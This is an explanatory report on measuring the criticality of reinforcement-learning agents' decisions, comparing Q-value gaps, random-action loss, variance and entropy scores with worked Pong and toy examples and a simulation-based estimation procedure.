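# Measuring which of an agent's decisions matter most

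## What does it mean for one decision to matter more than another?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts repeatedly to pursue a goal. Examples include a program that plays a video game, a controller that steers a car, and a language model that searches the web to answer a question. One run can involve thousands of decisions, and often a handful of them determine the outcome. Researchers use the term criticality for how much the expected outcome depends on what the agent does at a given moment. They have proposed many ways to compute it, and these can rank the same moments quite differently, largely because they compare the agent's action with different alternatives.

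The premise that few decisions matter has decent evidence behind it, at least for some agents. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, took a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web, looked at 294 decision points across 70 questions, and had the agent choose its next step afresh at each point. At more than half of the points a new choice had almost no effect on the final reward. At about a tenth of them the reward varied a great deal, with a standard deviation above 0.4. (A reward that flipped between 0 and 1 like a fair coin would have a standard deviation of 0.5.)

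Several kinds of people want to know which of an agent's decisions matter most. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyst who has to explain a failure, such as a shipment that arrived 20 hours late after a series of detours, from a record that may run to millions of steps. It also describes a team that supervises several drones or self-driving trucks and cannot watch all of them all the time. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) considers someone deciding whether to use a robot at all. A passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still does not know which situations it handles badly, but seeing that the car treats stopping at an empty crosswalk as critical may give them a specific reason to decline the ride. People who train agents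 can also use this information to concentrate training on the steps that matter most.

### The basic terms, in a game of Pong

Pong is Atari's version of table tennis. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page describes an edition in which the agent controls the right paddle against a computer opponent. The agent wins a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own.

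The state is the situation at one moment, which in Pong means the positions and movements of the ball and both paddles. An action is one of the moves open to the agent. Pong has six button combinations, two each for up, down and stay. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A policy may be deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state, or it may draw the action at random from a distribution.

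After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that the designer assigns to events. In Pong it is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that comes *k* steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

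The rest of this report relies mainly on two expectations. The value of a state, *V(s)*, is the expected return if the agent starts in state *s* and follows its policy. The Q-value, *Q(s, a)*, is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, even if the policy would not have chosen it, and follows the policy afterwards.

In an invented example, an agent that plays well can expect a return of 0.5 as long as it keeps the rally going, but −0.6 if it misses the ball, because later rallies partly make up for the lost point. When the ball is at the far end of the court, up, down and stay all have a Q-value of 0.5, because the agent has plenty of time to undo a wrong move. When the ball is about to arrive just above the paddle, up still has a Q-value of 0.5, but down and stay have −0.6. The agent's policy chooses up, so the value of the state is 0.5 in both cases. Value alone therefore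 cannot distinguish the state where the choice matters from the one where it doesn't, because the difference is in the returns the agent could expect from the other actions.

### A general formula

Most of the measures in this field are versions of one subtraction, or close relatives of it:

*criticality of s = (expected return from s under the policy) − (expected return from s when the next n actions come from a baseline distribution and the policy then resumes)*

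The baseline distribution is whatever the replacement action comes from: a uniform draw over all actions, the worst action, an expert's choice. If only one action changes (*n* = 1) and the policy is deterministic, the formula reduces to

*C(s) = Q(s, chosen action) − Σₐ b(a | s) · Q(s, a)*

where *b(a | s)* is the probability that the baseline picks action *a*. In words, it is the Q-value of what the agent does minus the average Q-value of what the baseline would do. With a uniform baseline the Pong state with the ball far away scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The state with the ball close scores 0.5 − (0.5 − 0.6 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.73.

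Grushin and colleagues use this uniform baseline for any number of consecutive steps. They call the result true criticality, which is called random-action loss here, and estimate it by simulating the future many times. The random draw includes the action the policy would have taken anyway, so with four actions, a quarter of the draws change nothing, which shrinks the score a little.

For *n* greater than 1 the formula breaks up neatly. Take any state *sₖ* that the disturbed run passes through. The one-step loss there is *V(sₖ)* minus the expected value of the next reward plus *γV(sₖ₊₁)*. Multiply each such loss by γᵏ and add them up over the *n* disturbed steps. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and what remains is *V(s)* minus the expected return of the whole disturbed run. So:

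*n-step loss from s = Σ γᵏ · E[one-step loss at sₖ], for k = 0 to n − 1*

Kakade and Langford published the general identity in 2002 as the performance difference lemma, and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the same cancelling argument. The sum is over the states that the disturbed run visits, which an undisturbed agent might never have reached. This is why a state in Pong where the ball is far away can score zero for one random action and much more for twenty. The early terms are all zero, but by the time the ball arrives, the paddle may be too far away to reach it, which makes the last few terms large.

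### Three states that the scores rank differently

This example has a deterministic policy and three states, each with four actions. Each list of Q-values starts with the value of the policy's own action. Correctable loss is the additional return the agent would have gained by choosing a better available action.

| State | Q-values | Random-action loss | Best minus worst | Correctable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
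| A | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10, 10, 10, −20 | 7.5 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 0, 10, 0, 0 | −2.5 | 10 | 10 |

The average Q-value is 2.5 in all three states. In state A, only one move is right, and the agent makes it; any other move forfeits the 10. In state B, three moves are equally good and the fourth loses 30 relative to them. Random-action loss is 7.5 in both states, because a three-in-four chance of losing 10 has the same average as a one-in-four chance of losing 30. The gap between the best and worst moves is three times as large in B as in A.

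In state C, the agent mistakenly takes an action worth 0 when one worth 10 is available. A random action would do better on average, so the random-action loss is negative, and a supervisor who sorted states by that score would put C at the bottom of the list despite the mistake. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In a game where the agent's own bad move destroys it, their true criticality is low when it makes that move, and they list an alternative definition as future work.

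Best minus worst equals what the agent could still lose (chosen minus worst) plus what it is already losing (best minus chosen). For B that is 30 + 0, and for C it is 0 + 10. Huang and colleagues use the gap between the best action and the average action, which is the sum of random-action loss and correctable loss. That is 7.5 + 0 for A and B and −2.5 + 10 for C, so the gap is 7.5 in all three states. A score based on the best action therefore has the advantage of flagging state C, but it doesn't distinguish between an agent that is choosing well in an important state and one that is choosing badly.

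### What the formula leaves open

Whoever uses the formula has to settle four things: the baseline, the number of steps, the continuation policy and the outcome to measure.

The choice of baseline affects the ranking the most. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a car on a straight, empty road. Almost nothing the driver might do there matters, such as changing speed or turning the wheel slightly, but a sudden swerve could put the car into a wall. State B is the same kind of situation. If the baseline is the worst action, the empty road counts as critical, and so does nearly every other second of driving. Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. If the agent takes the worst action in state B one time in a thousand, the state's expected loss falls from 7.5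 to 0.03.

A uniform baseline depends on how the designer lists the actions. If state A gets a second button that does the same thing as the correct one, the random-action loss drops from 7.5 to 6, even though the possible outcomes are the same. Pong avoids this problem only because each of its three effects happens to have two buttons.

In robotics, where actions are continuous, a uniform draw includes wild movements that no trained controller would make. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers only replacements close to an expert's action and takes the worst result among them. On a task where a robot arm picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, this score peaks while the gripper lines up over the handle, before it has touched anything. Two scores based on Q-values across all possible actions peak during the phases of contact instead. The paper's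 explanation is that the states most sensitive to arbitrary actions need not be the ones most vulnerable to small, realistic errors. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat any one of these scores as *the* importance of a state.

Shen and colleagues draw the replacement from the agent's own policy. With that baseline, the formula always gives zero for *n* = 1, because the average Q-value under the policy is the value of the state. They measure the spread of outcomes instead, so their result is a standard deviation.

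The choice of *n* depends on whether the failure of interest is a single mistake or a longer lapse. The *n*-step loss is the discounted sum of the one-step losses along the disturbed run, so a state's *n*-step score can come entirely from losses at later states.

The continuation policy, which acts after the replaced decision, determines how much of a mistake gets repaired. In the Pong example, a wrong move with the ball halfway across loses nothing if the agent always gets back in time. If it gets back only half the time, the same move loses 0.55. Skill can also raise criticality. Spielberg and Azaria point out that a position from which a basketball player could try a three-point shot is less critical for a novice, who will probably miss anyway, than for a professional. Criticality therefore depends on both the state and the policy, so the scores go out of date when the agent learns. Grushin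 and colleagues considered measuring against an optimal policy, which would make the score a property of the environment alone, but rejected the idea because finding an optimal policy may be intractable.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where adjusting the policy improves performance most, which is close to correctable loss. In the test task, an agent has to walk to a key, pick it up, walk to a door and open it. Some of the steps on the way to the key are critical. The paper traces one of these cases to flaws in the starting policy, so a policy that already walked well would have had nothing to correct there.

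How much a decision matters also depends on how the outcome is measured, and even the discount factor γ makes a difference. In a small example from Murphy's survey, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor of three cells, with a reward of 1 just past one end. If it steps towards the reward it arrives on its second move, and if it steps away first it arrives on its fourth. With γ = 0.9 the two Q-values are 0.9 and about 0.73, so the choice matters somewhat. With γ = 1 both are 1, since the agent gets there eventually, and with γ = 0 both are 0, since only the immediate reward counts, so in either case the choice has no criticality. Grushin and colleagues keep the discounting because the agent learned to maximise discounted reward, though they grant that a game's undiscounted score may mean more to a user.

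One can also measure the spread of the outcome rather than its average loss. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2019) uses a score proportional to the variance of the Q-values across actions, so a state with only one available action scores zero. Grushin and colleagues object using two cases with 21 actions each. In the first, the policy's action earns 100 and all the others earn −100, so departing from the policy lowers the reward by 200. In the second, the rewards run in even steps from −100 to 100 and the policy takes the best action, so replacing it with a random one lowers the reward by 100 on average. Yet the variance is higher in the second case, at about 3,667 compared with 1,814 in the first. The objection is sound if the concern is that the agent will depart from a good policy. But variance doesn't assume that the policy is good, and it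 gives states A and C the same score.

The strictest test compares whole distributions of returns. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call a state routine if every action that the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of returns, and critical otherwise. Their example is a coding agent debugging a program. Deciding whether the fault lies in the parser or the optimiser affects everything that follows. Once the agent has decided to look at the failing tests, it hardly matters whether it runs the full suite, runs the one failing test or reads a saved log. Under this definition, a choice between a guaranteed return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 is critical, although both actions have the same Q-value. But the definition counts only actions that the policy might take, so every state is routine for a deterministic policy, including state B with its −20. Pernot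 and Retault treat the sharp division as an idealisation and expect real states to lie on a spectrum.

### Criticality and risk

A state's criticality is different from its danger. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) defines the risk of a state as the probability that an agent following its policy from there ends in an error state, one where control stops with damage or injury. This risk depends on what is likely to happen if the agent follows its policy, while criticality also depends on what would happen if it acted differently.

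Risk and criticality can each be high when the other is low. A strong Pong player with the ball an inch from its paddle has almost no risk of losing the point, yet the state is as critical as any in the game. In a state whose four Q-values are all −20, the expected outcome is very bad, but random-action loss, best minus worst and correctable loss are all zero because the choice of action makes no difference.

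Such states occur outside toy examples. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied intensive-care records of patients with sepsis and looked for dead-ends, conditions from which a patient will die whatever treatments follow. They set the reward to −1 for a death and 0 for everything else, without discounting, and proved that a state is a dead-end exactly when every treatment has an optimal Q-value of −1 (its value if the best possible treatment follows at every later step). In the small maze they use as an illustration, an agent that has entered a dead-end may keep wandering for a random number of steps, still choosing a direction at each one.

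An alarm based on risk would sound throughout that stretch, while one based on criticality would stay silent. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the states next to a dead-end are possibly the most important to flag, since they may offer the last chance to avoid failure. They estimate that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death.

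## What do Q-value gaps and policy entropy measure?

Measuring criticality directly requires running the agent from the same state many times, which is usually too slow to do while the agent is working. But many agents already estimate a Q-value or output a probability for each action, and researchers have used these numbers to build several quick scores for criticality. Each score depends on an assumption about what the agent might do instead.

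### Best minus worst

The oldest of these scores is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state:

*I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)*

According to *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), Clouse (1996) introduced the Q-value gap in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* to estimate a learner's confidence. The learner asked a teacher for advice when the gap was small, which indicated low confidence. Torrey and Taylor instead compute the gap from the Q-values of a fully trained teacher, which offers advice when the gap is large. The two uses are compatible, because a small gap in a half-trained agent may only mean that it hasn't yet learned to tell the actions apart.

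Torrey and Taylor tested the idea on Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. When teacher and student were of the same kind, advice at large-gap states helped slightly more than the same amount given at the very start. When they differed in learning algorithm or in how they represented the game, two of the four pairings showed no significant difference between the two methods. The comparison slightly favours the gap because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best one. Students did better still when they announced each move in advance and the teacher stepped in only if the gap was large and the move was wrong. A large gap means that a bad move would greatly lower the expected score, but it doesn't show whether the student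 is about to make one.

Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, say that using best minus worst means pessimistically assuming the student will take the worst action. They tried replacing the worst action with the one the student intended, which makes the score the teacher's estimate of the correctable loss. With weaker Pac-Man students, this version did slightly worse than the pessimistic one, even though it should suit the individual student better.

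The score is still in use. The baseline in *From Actions to Words* (2025) is HIGHLIGHTS, a method that summarises an agent's behaviour by showing the states with the largest gaps and the moments around them.

### Best minus average, and variance

Huang and colleagues count a state as critical if acting randomly there would turn out much worse than acting optimally. For *m* available actions, their score is

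*maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/m) · Σₐ Q(s, a)*

The second term is the expected return after a uniformly random action, so this score assumes a uniform baseline.

Variance also depends on all the actions. In their first paper on criticality, Spielberg and Azaria tied the score to the variance of the optimal Q-function, which assumes perfect play after the current action. They later dropped the optimal policy from the definition so that human trainers, who often don't know the optimal policy, could supply the scores.

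Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, gave the variance a clearer meaning. They define the importance of a state as the amount by which choosing an action reduces the variance of the return. Let *G* be the return from state *s*. Before the choice its variance is *Var(G)*, and after the choice it is *Var(G | a)*, which one averages over the actions:

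*importance = Var(G) − E[Var(G | a)]*

A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The mean return after action *a* is *Q(s, a)* by definition, so the two terms are

*Var(G) = E[G²] − (E[G])²*

*E[Var(G | a)] = E[G²] − E[Q(s, a)²]*

Subtracting the second from the first removes *E[G²]*. The mean of *G* equals the mean of the Q-values, so what remains is

*importance = E[Q(s, a)²] − (E[Q(s, a)])² = Var(Q(s, a))*

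For example, suppose going left returns 8 or 12 with equal probability, and going right returns −2 or 2 with equal probability. An agent that picks a direction by tossing a coin faces four equally likely returns with a variance of 29. Once it has picked, the variance is 4 either way. The choice removes 25, which is the variance of the two Q-values, 10 and 0.

The identity removes the need to estimate the whole distribution of returns. It holds for any distribution over actions, and Karino and colleagues choose the uniform one so that every action counts equally.

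This is how the three scores rate the three states from the earlier example:

| Score | Replacement action it assumes | A: 10, 0, 0, 0 | B: 10, 10, 10, −20 | C: 0, 10, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | The worst one | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Best minus average | A uniform draw | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Variance of Q | A uniform draw | 18.75 | 168.75 | 18.75 |

B has a much higher variance because squaring gives extra weight to the one disastrous action. The size of this effect depends on how many harmless actions are also available. If one action out of *m* loses an amount *L* and the others are equally good, the variance is *L²(m − 1)/m²*. With four actions and a loss of 30, the variance is 168.75. With 100 actions it is only about 9, while best minus worst stays at 30. This is why Spielberg and Azaria expect a low variance on their straight, empty road.

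### Scores from action probabilities

Some training methods produce a policy without Q-values for the separate actions, and then the probabilities have to serve instead. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) scores a state by the probability of the most preferred action minus that of the least preferred:

*c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)*

The idea is that when a well-trained agent strongly prefers one action, choosing another must lead to a much worse result. For agents that have only Q-values, the paper first converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to *exp(Q/T)*. The temperature *T* controls how strongly differences in Q-value affect the probabilities. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends measuring riskiness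 as the best Q-value minus the worst, but has to use a gap between action probabilities instead because of how its agent learns. It acknowledges that this substitute will usually be close to its separate measure of the agent's confidence.

Huang and colleagues also offer a score based on entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

*H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)*

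Entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action. With four actions, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, at about 1.39 using natural logarithms. A state is critical under this definition if the policy's entropy in that state is below a threshold.

All these scores depend on the temperature. If one converts the Q-values of the example states with softmax, the results are as follows (C has the same values as A in a different order, so it gets the same scores):

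| Temperature | Preference gap, A and C | Preference gap, B | Entropy, A and C | Entropy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

At temperature 1, nearly all the probability in state A goes to the one good action, while in state B three good actions share it, so A looks much more critical than B. At temperature 10, B looks slightly more critical on both measures, although the Q-values are the same.

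The entropy of a trained policy similarly depends on the training method. Standard reinforcement learning rewards only the return and, in some tasks, produces an almost deterministic policy. Huang and colleagues note that the entropy is then near zero everywhere, so every state looks critical. They therefore used soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus of *α · H(s)* to the reward at each step. An agent trained this way does best by acting randomly where the action makes little difference and consistently choosing good actions where it matters. The ideal policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to *exp(Q/α)*, where *Q* includes future bonuses, so *α* acts as a temperature.

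Even with this training, Huang and colleagues found the Q-value score more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to collect the entropy bonus without behaving randomly. Their example is action clipping, where the environment cuts any action outside the permitted range back to the limit. For instance, a policy might spread its steering commands evenly between 1 and 5 when the car's limit is 1. The entropy is high, yet the car makes the same full turn every time. If only a full turn avoids a crash, the state would wrongly be rated unimportant based on entropy, while accurate Q-values would still be far lower for other turns.

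### Why high entropy can also mean critical

Several groups instead treat *high* entropy as the sign of a critical state. Shen and colleagues argue that an agent spreads its probability when several options look plausible and the right one is hard to identify. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trains language models on only the 20% of tokens (the word fragments they produce) with the highest entropy, and attributes most of the improvement in reasoning to those tokens. *DiVeR* (2026) applies a related idea to robots. It samples several candidate actions from the policy and measures how far apart they are in the network's internal representation. In its examples, the candidates are close together while the arm moves through free space and spread out before a grasp.

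Both readings can be correct, because they assume different baselines. Suppose a strong Pong agent moves up with probability 0.999 when the ball is about to arrive above its paddle. Replacing that action with a uniformly random one would probably lose the point, so low entropy is a good sign that a state is critical relative to a uniform baseline. If the replacement is instead drawn from the agent's own policy, it will almost certainly be up again, and nothing changes. Relative to that baseline, a state can matter only if the policy sometimes chooses different actions there.

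Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, proves that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the Q-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is at most 1 − *Σₐ π(a | s)²*. Because *V(s)* is an average in which action *a* already has weight *π(a | s)*, *Q(s, a)* and *V(s)* differ by at most 1 − *π(a | s)*. Squaring that difference and averaging over the policy gives at most *Σₐ π(a | s) · (1 − π(a | s))²*, which is no larger than the bound. If a language model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the bound is about 0.02, so resampling that token cannot change the expected reward much on average, whatever follows either token.

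The bound can show only that a state is not critical. A model that divides its probability among paraphrases of one sentence has high entropy, even though all its options are worth the same. Li therefore proposes using the spread of probabilities as a first filter, then checking the remaining states with rollouts or a learned value estimate. *DiVeR*'s measure should be interpreted with the same caution, since a robot that could grasp a cup equally well from four sides might show widely scattered candidates.

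Shen and colleagues checked their version against the measured spread of rewards. High-criticality states had higher entropy, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.42. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen high-criticality state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen state from the other group about 71% of the time. That is good enough for deciding where to run simulations, but it would be a weak basis for judging a single step.

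Policy-weighted variance is also ambiguous. If an agent has two actions whose values differ by *Δ*, and its policy takes the less likely one with probability *ε*, the variance is *ε(1 − ε)Δ²*. This is 0.01 for an even choice with a value difference of 0.2, and almost the same, 0.0099, for a 1% chance of an action that changes the value by 1. The first is a frequent choice with modest stakes, while the second could be a rare disaster. Li shows that variance and entropy together distinguish such cases, although neither does alone.

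### Errors in learned Q-values

The formulas assume accurate Q-values, but a trained agent has only estimates. These tend to be least reliable for actions the agent has rarely tried, and in a well-trained agent the worst action is usually one of them. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case during training in which a larger entropy bonus spread the policy over the whole range of actions. The network then had to estimate Q-values where it had hardly any data, and the estimates diverged.

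Even small random errors in Q-value estimates create gaps between equally good actions, so a state can look critical only because its estimates are noisy. Suppose four actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates will average about 2.1, and the gap between the highest estimate and the mean will average about 1.0. With 18 actions, the full set on an Atari console, these averages rise to about 3.6 and 1.8.

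Something like this may have happened in Torrey and Taylor's second test, Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Each step gives a reward of -1, and a trained agent needs about 150 steps. Yet in several pairings the best threshold for giving advice was a Q-value gap of 175 or more. Taken literally, a gap that large means one wrong push loses more reward than starting again from the bottom, which is hard to believe if the trained policy takes over right after the push. A likely explanation is that Torrey and Taylor began training with pessimistically low Q-values, and the values of actions the teacher seldom tried stayed too low. The gaps may still have ranked states usefully, but their size probably didn't measure a real loss.

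Q-values also depend on the policy followed afterward. Fachantidis and colleagues point out that a teacher's Q-values are correct only if the student follows the teacher's policy after taking the advice, but most students go back to their own. For example, a person playing Pac-Man may care mainly about surviving the next few seconds, and may gain nothing from the first move of a long plan they won't carry out.

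### How the scores change during training

The scores depend on what the agent has learned, so they change as it learns. Karino and colleagues used them during training. In the 10% of states with the highest variance, their agent took the action with the highest Q-value 95% of the time. It explored more in other states to keep the overall amount of exploration about the same. In one test, a maze of 121 cells was divided by a column of cliffs with a single gap, and after 100,000 steps the gap had the highest score. The median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450, across 100 runs of each method. The agent also learned faster in Breakout, an Atari game played with a bat and ball, and in a simulated walking task. These results show that the variance can usefully direct exploration even while the Q-values are still imperfect.

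In the walking task, Karino and colleagues also compared the ten highest-scoring states at each stage of training with the ten highest-scoring states at the end. In the two runs they show, returns rose sharply soon after the sets began to match. They suggest that finding a few especially critical states speeds up learning. The evidence is thin, because their measure of agreement requires only one state from each set to be close to each other, and they take the final scores as correct. Better Q-values could also explain both the closer match and the higher returns.

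Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that agents can also lose this information. They trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes each in a continuous version of the cliff maze, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and touching a cliff gives −1 and ends the run. Five agents followed a fixed schedule that gradually reduced random exploration, and five followed an adaptive schedule that reduced it only when the average reward reached a new high. Both groups levelled off at similar rewards after about 1,200 episodes, and both visited the gap roughly 6,000 times. But in heatmaps from one agent of each kind, the gap faded under the fixed schedule and stayed prominent under the adaptive one.

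This looks like a real error in the Q-values. The gap is 0.3 units high and each step covers 0.5, so any move up or down hits a cliff, however skilled the agent is, and the variance there should stay high. But the heatmaps show normalised values. If each map has its own scale, the gap could fade just because the variance rose elsewhere.

A second experiment used a highway simulator with five driving actions and four difficult traffic scenes. Under the fixed schedule, the average variance rose for roughly the first 1,000 episodes and then fell in all four scenes, while rewards kept improving. Under the adaptive schedule, the variance held steady or rose in three scenes and fell in the fourth after about episode 1,500. Here, some of the decline could be a real drop in criticality, because a better driver can recover from more mistakes. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues tracked only the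 learned Q-values, so they cannot separate forgetting from improved recovery. They acknowledge that a high variance may reflect the network's uncertainty rather than criticality.

Their explanation is that an agent needs varied experience of critical states to keep recognising them. The maze results fit this only partly. The agents that lost the gap had tried the four directions there more evenly, including the two fatal ones, while those that kept it moved mostly left and right. The paper therefore uses the term "targeted" diversity, but it doesn't test which experiences an agent needs. The study does show that two agents can earn similar rewards and still assign very different scores to the same state.

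### Adding progress towards the goal

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, try to improve best minus worst by multiplying it by a second factor. They average the product over all the steps of each run to find the best whole run in a large collection. The factor that worked best among those they tried was the value of the current state divided by the value of the final state, with any minus sign removed. They intend it to measure closeness to the goal.

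They collected runs throughout training, good and bad, and compared the five that each score ranked highest. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the top five by the plain gap averaged a reward of 117 and lasted the full 1,000 steps allowed. The top five by the new score averaged 207 and took 319 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height, the difference was small: 68.8 steps compared with 70.0.

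Clifford F and colleagues then took the best run under each score, forced a different action at each step in turn, and let the policy continue. Every such change to the new score's best run made the outcome worse in the main comparisons, while some changes to the plain gap's best run made it better.

The experiment shows that the new score finds good runs, which is a different task from finding important decisions. Multiplying by value favours states where the agent is doing well, and a good run is harder to improve on. A state just before a crash may offer the last chance to save the craft, yet its low value would lower its score. The factor is also hard to interpret in Acrobot. Each step there gives a reward of -1, so accurate values are most negative far from the goal, and the ratio would be largest at the start. Clifford F and colleagues say the method offers less insight for a fully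 trained agent, whose runs are nearly all equally good, and propose looking for the few critical states within a single run instead.

### Scores without a readable scale

A supervisor who sees a score of 40 needs to know whether to intervene. A Q-value gap is at least in units of reward, though these may mean little outside training. Variance is in squared reward, and entropy isn't in units of reward. Thresholds don't work well across settings either. Within Pac-Man alone, Torrey and Taylor's best threshold ranged from 20 to 250, depending on the teacher and the student. Karino and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling the top 10% of states as critical, but then every task has the same share of critical states, even one in which no decision matters.

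An agent's choice of action may also have little visible effect in the states with the largest Q-value gaps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) aimed to show people what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and first chose states by their Q-value gaps. After one changed action, the agents returned to their original path and the two runs looked almost the same, so the researchers had to choose states by another method.

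Grushin and colleagues wanted a score that users could understand and researchers could check against a measured quantity. They kept the quick scores as proxies for random-action loss, but *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the relationship between the two is often quite noisy.

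## How much reward is lost when the agent acts at random?

To check whether a quick score is accurate, researchers usually ran the agent, forced random or deliberately bad actions at the moments with the highest scores, and recorded how far the total reward fell. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* criticises this test because it ignores every moment with a low score, so a score can pass even if it is low at dangerous moments. Huang and colleagues relied on human judgement instead. They showed 72 people six positions from Pong, and the participants agreed that only two were critical, both with the ball about to reach the paddle. This works for a simple game, but it doesn't produce a number, and it needs people who understand the task.

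Grushin and colleagues use random-action loss, the expected drop in return when the agent takes its next *n* actions at random. They measure it by simulation at moments with both low and high scores.

### Estimating the loss in a simulator

The estimate for one moment takes five steps:

1. Save the simulator's state at that moment.
2. Let the policy continue for *h* steps and add up the discounted rewards.
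3. Reload the saved state, take *n* random actions, let the policy continue until step *h*, and add up the rewards again.
4. Subtract the second total from the first.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the average difference is precise enough.

Suppose an undisturbed Pong agent would win the current point 40 steps from now. With a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted reward is 0.67. In one disturbed run, the agent loses the point after 20 steps, for a discounted reward of −0.82, so the difference is 1.49 (ignoring later points). In another, it recovers and still wins on the fortieth step, so the difference is 0. The random-action loss is the average difference over many such runs.

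This procedure needs a simulator that can return to a saved state. It also uses only one undisturbed run, which is enough only if the same state always leads to the same future. Grushin and colleagues used the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for running Atari games in research, which can save and reload states. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the version then in use, each combination of state and joystick input led to exactly one next state.

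But a deterministic game isn't enough if the policy is noisy. Grushin and colleagues report that their implementation of APE-X, one of the two training methods they used, adds noise to the Q-values even after training, so the agent may respond differently to the same screen. Any luck in the single undisturbed run then affects every subtraction. If the agent loses a point in that run that it would usually win, acting at random will look safer than it is. More disturbed runs can't correct this, because step 4 compares them all with the reward from the same undisturbed run.

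Anyone repeating the experiment today would also have to choose the right version of the games. In the current "v5" versions, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Machado and colleagues recommended these "sticky actions" because an agent could otherwise score highly by memorising a sequence of moves. With sticky actions, the undisturbed return also has to be averaged over many runs. If both averages use the same number of equally variable runs, the error in their difference is about 1.4 times the error in either one.

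### How long and how often to simulate

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and stopping early misses any loss that comes later. To choose the horizon *h*, Grushin and colleagues assume that the disturbance reduces the expected reward by the same amount, *Δ*, at every later step. The whole discounted loss is then *Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ)*, and the part from step *h* onwards is *Δγʰ/(1 − γ)*. Dividing the second by the first gives the missing share:

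*share of the loss beyond the horizon = γʰ*

They wanted this share to be at most 1%, with γ = 0.99. Solving 0.99ʰ = 0.01 gives *h* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, which rounds up to 459 steps. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and agents commonly repeat each action for four frames, so 459 steps are about half a minute of play.

The assumption of a constant reduction is unrealistic, since a Pong agent loses points at particular moments. The cut-off has little effect, because a point lost at step 500 would have contributed less than 0.007. Discounting is a more serious limitation. At 15 steps a second, a mistake that loses the agent a point a minute later has a random-action loss of about 0.0001, however long the simulation runs. This may be reasonable for Pong, but someone supervising a delivery truck might care a lot about a wrong turn whose consequences appear an hour later.

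The number of disturbed runs, *N*, depends on how much their results vary. If *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, then with 95% confidence the error in their average is at most about

*1.96 · s / √N*

The multiplier is a little higher for small *N*. Grushin and colleagues recalculate the margin of error after each run and stop once it is 0.2 or less, with a minimum of ten runs. This takes about 24 runs for a moment where *s* is 0.5 and about 384 where *s* is 2.

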